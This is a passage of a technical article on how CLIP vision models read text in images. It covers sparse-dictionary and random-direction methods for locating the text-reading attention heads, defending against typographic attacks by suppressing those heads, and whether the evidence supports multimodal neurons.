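| Text Attribution Score, one dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
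| Attribution without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 | not tested | not tested |

Separate encoders clearly help the Clarity Score, which needs no examples of added text. They don't help the Text Attribution Score, which ranks the heads better with no dictionary than with either a single dictionary or separate encoders. The single dictionary also reconstructs the layer more accurately, leaving 7 to 9% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16, compared with 9 to 12% for separate encoders.

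In the single dictionary, a feature's main head supplied only 10 to 14% of its strength, not much more than the 6 to 8% expected by chance. The features therefore spread over many heads when they weren't restricted to one. The transcoder assigns each feature to one head by design, so this assignment isn't evidence that CLIP keeps each concept in one head.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues) removed the training step. They drew random directions in each head's output space and computed the normalized Text Attribution Score for them as if they were learned features. They then averaged the scores for each head and selected heads more than about one standard deviation above the layer's mean. This took under a minute per model and used 1,280 images.

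The results were about as good as with trained features. Average accuracy was 71.7% on RTA-100 (70.8% with trained features) and 77.0% on edited ImageNet (76.7%), while accuracy on clean images was 81.0% (81.1%). In ViT-H/14, suppressing only four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, and suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3%.

The paper compares the random draws to lottery tickets. If a random direction has probability $p$ of separating the text from everything else, the number of directions needed to find at least one with probability $P$ is

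$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.01$, for instance, 299 directions give a 95% chance of at least one hit, and a head with 64 dimensions gets 1,024 directions. This argument doesn't quite explain the method's success, because the method averages over all the directions, including the many that miss. The average probably reflects how strongly the head attends to text and how much the information it takes from there differs from the rest of the image. Sparse features help show what a head responds to, but they aren't needed to find the heads that read text.

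Sparse features can also be suppressed. Joseph and colleagues suppressed SAE features that respond to images with text, using the residual stream of a ViT-B-32. In 2025, they reported the best defence at the time and found that suppression works best in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues describe that performance as comparable to Defense-Prefix, but left the method out of their own comparison because they had limited access to its code. These studies therefore don't directly test whether heads or residual-stream features are the better target.

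### Separate routes or separate concepts?

The results on attention heads show that the class token gets information about written words and information about objects largely from different heads. They don't show that CLIP has separate concepts for the food pizza and the word "pizza".

A typographic attack can work even if no unit in the model responds to both photographs of a thing and its written name. Suppose an image shows a dog with "pizza" written on it, and the two coordinates of the output stand for "dog" and "pizza". An object head adds $(2,0)$ and a reading head adds $(0,3)$, so the output is $(2,3)$ and CLIP labels the image "pizza". Without the reading head, the output is $(2,0)$ and the label is "dog". The attack succeeds because both heads write into the same joint space, though no unit inside this model responds to both photographs of pizza and the word. So CLIP's vulnerability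 to typographic attacks is not, by itself, good evidence for multimodal neurons.

But the same experiment would also succeed if Goh's explanation were right. Suppose a neuron in a late MLP layer responds to pizza, and one head supplies it with information from pictures while another supplies it with information from words. Switching off the second head would stop the word "pizza" from activating the neuron, but a picture of a pizza would still activate it. Typographic attacks would fail and object recognition would survive, as they would if pictures and words didn't share a neuron.

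Silencing the neuron would distinguish the two cases. If the routes for words and pictures join at the neuron, silencing it should weaken attacks with the word "pizza" and also make CLIP worse at recognizing real pizzas, even with all the heads left on. If the routes stay separate until the output, silencing any single neuron should not have both effects. The experiments on heads don't include this test.

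A vision transformer could combine information about written words with information about objects. The head with the highest attention score in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12, so many later MLP neurons could combine what it adds to the class token with information about objects. The reading heads that Liu's team selected are in the last fifth of the layers, so fewer neurons come after them. Words and objects could also be combined earlier, in the image patches. The same MLP neuron might be active on a patch that shows a pizza and on a patch that shows the word "pizza", before different heads carry the two results to the class token.

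Dyslexify could not have found such a neuron because it considers only heads. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, included MLPs when they looked for the parts of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 that make it vulnerable to typographic attacks. They treat the network as a graph of heads and MLP layers, test the connections by removing them one at a time, and keep those that the behaviour depends on. Suppressing the resulting circuit also defends against the attacks. But each MLP layer is a single node in this graph, so the method can show that a layer is involved but not which of its thousands of neurons are.

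The ResNet neurons that Goh's team described come before the pooling heads, so the order is reversed. Neuron 244 can be active both where the word "spider" is written and where a spider is shown, and the heads can then weight the two locations differently. A ResNet could therefore contain neurons that respond to both words and pictures even if its heads ignored all text. None of the head and feature experiments described here uses a ResNet, and none traces neuron 244 or the finance neuron that inspired the dollar-sign attack.
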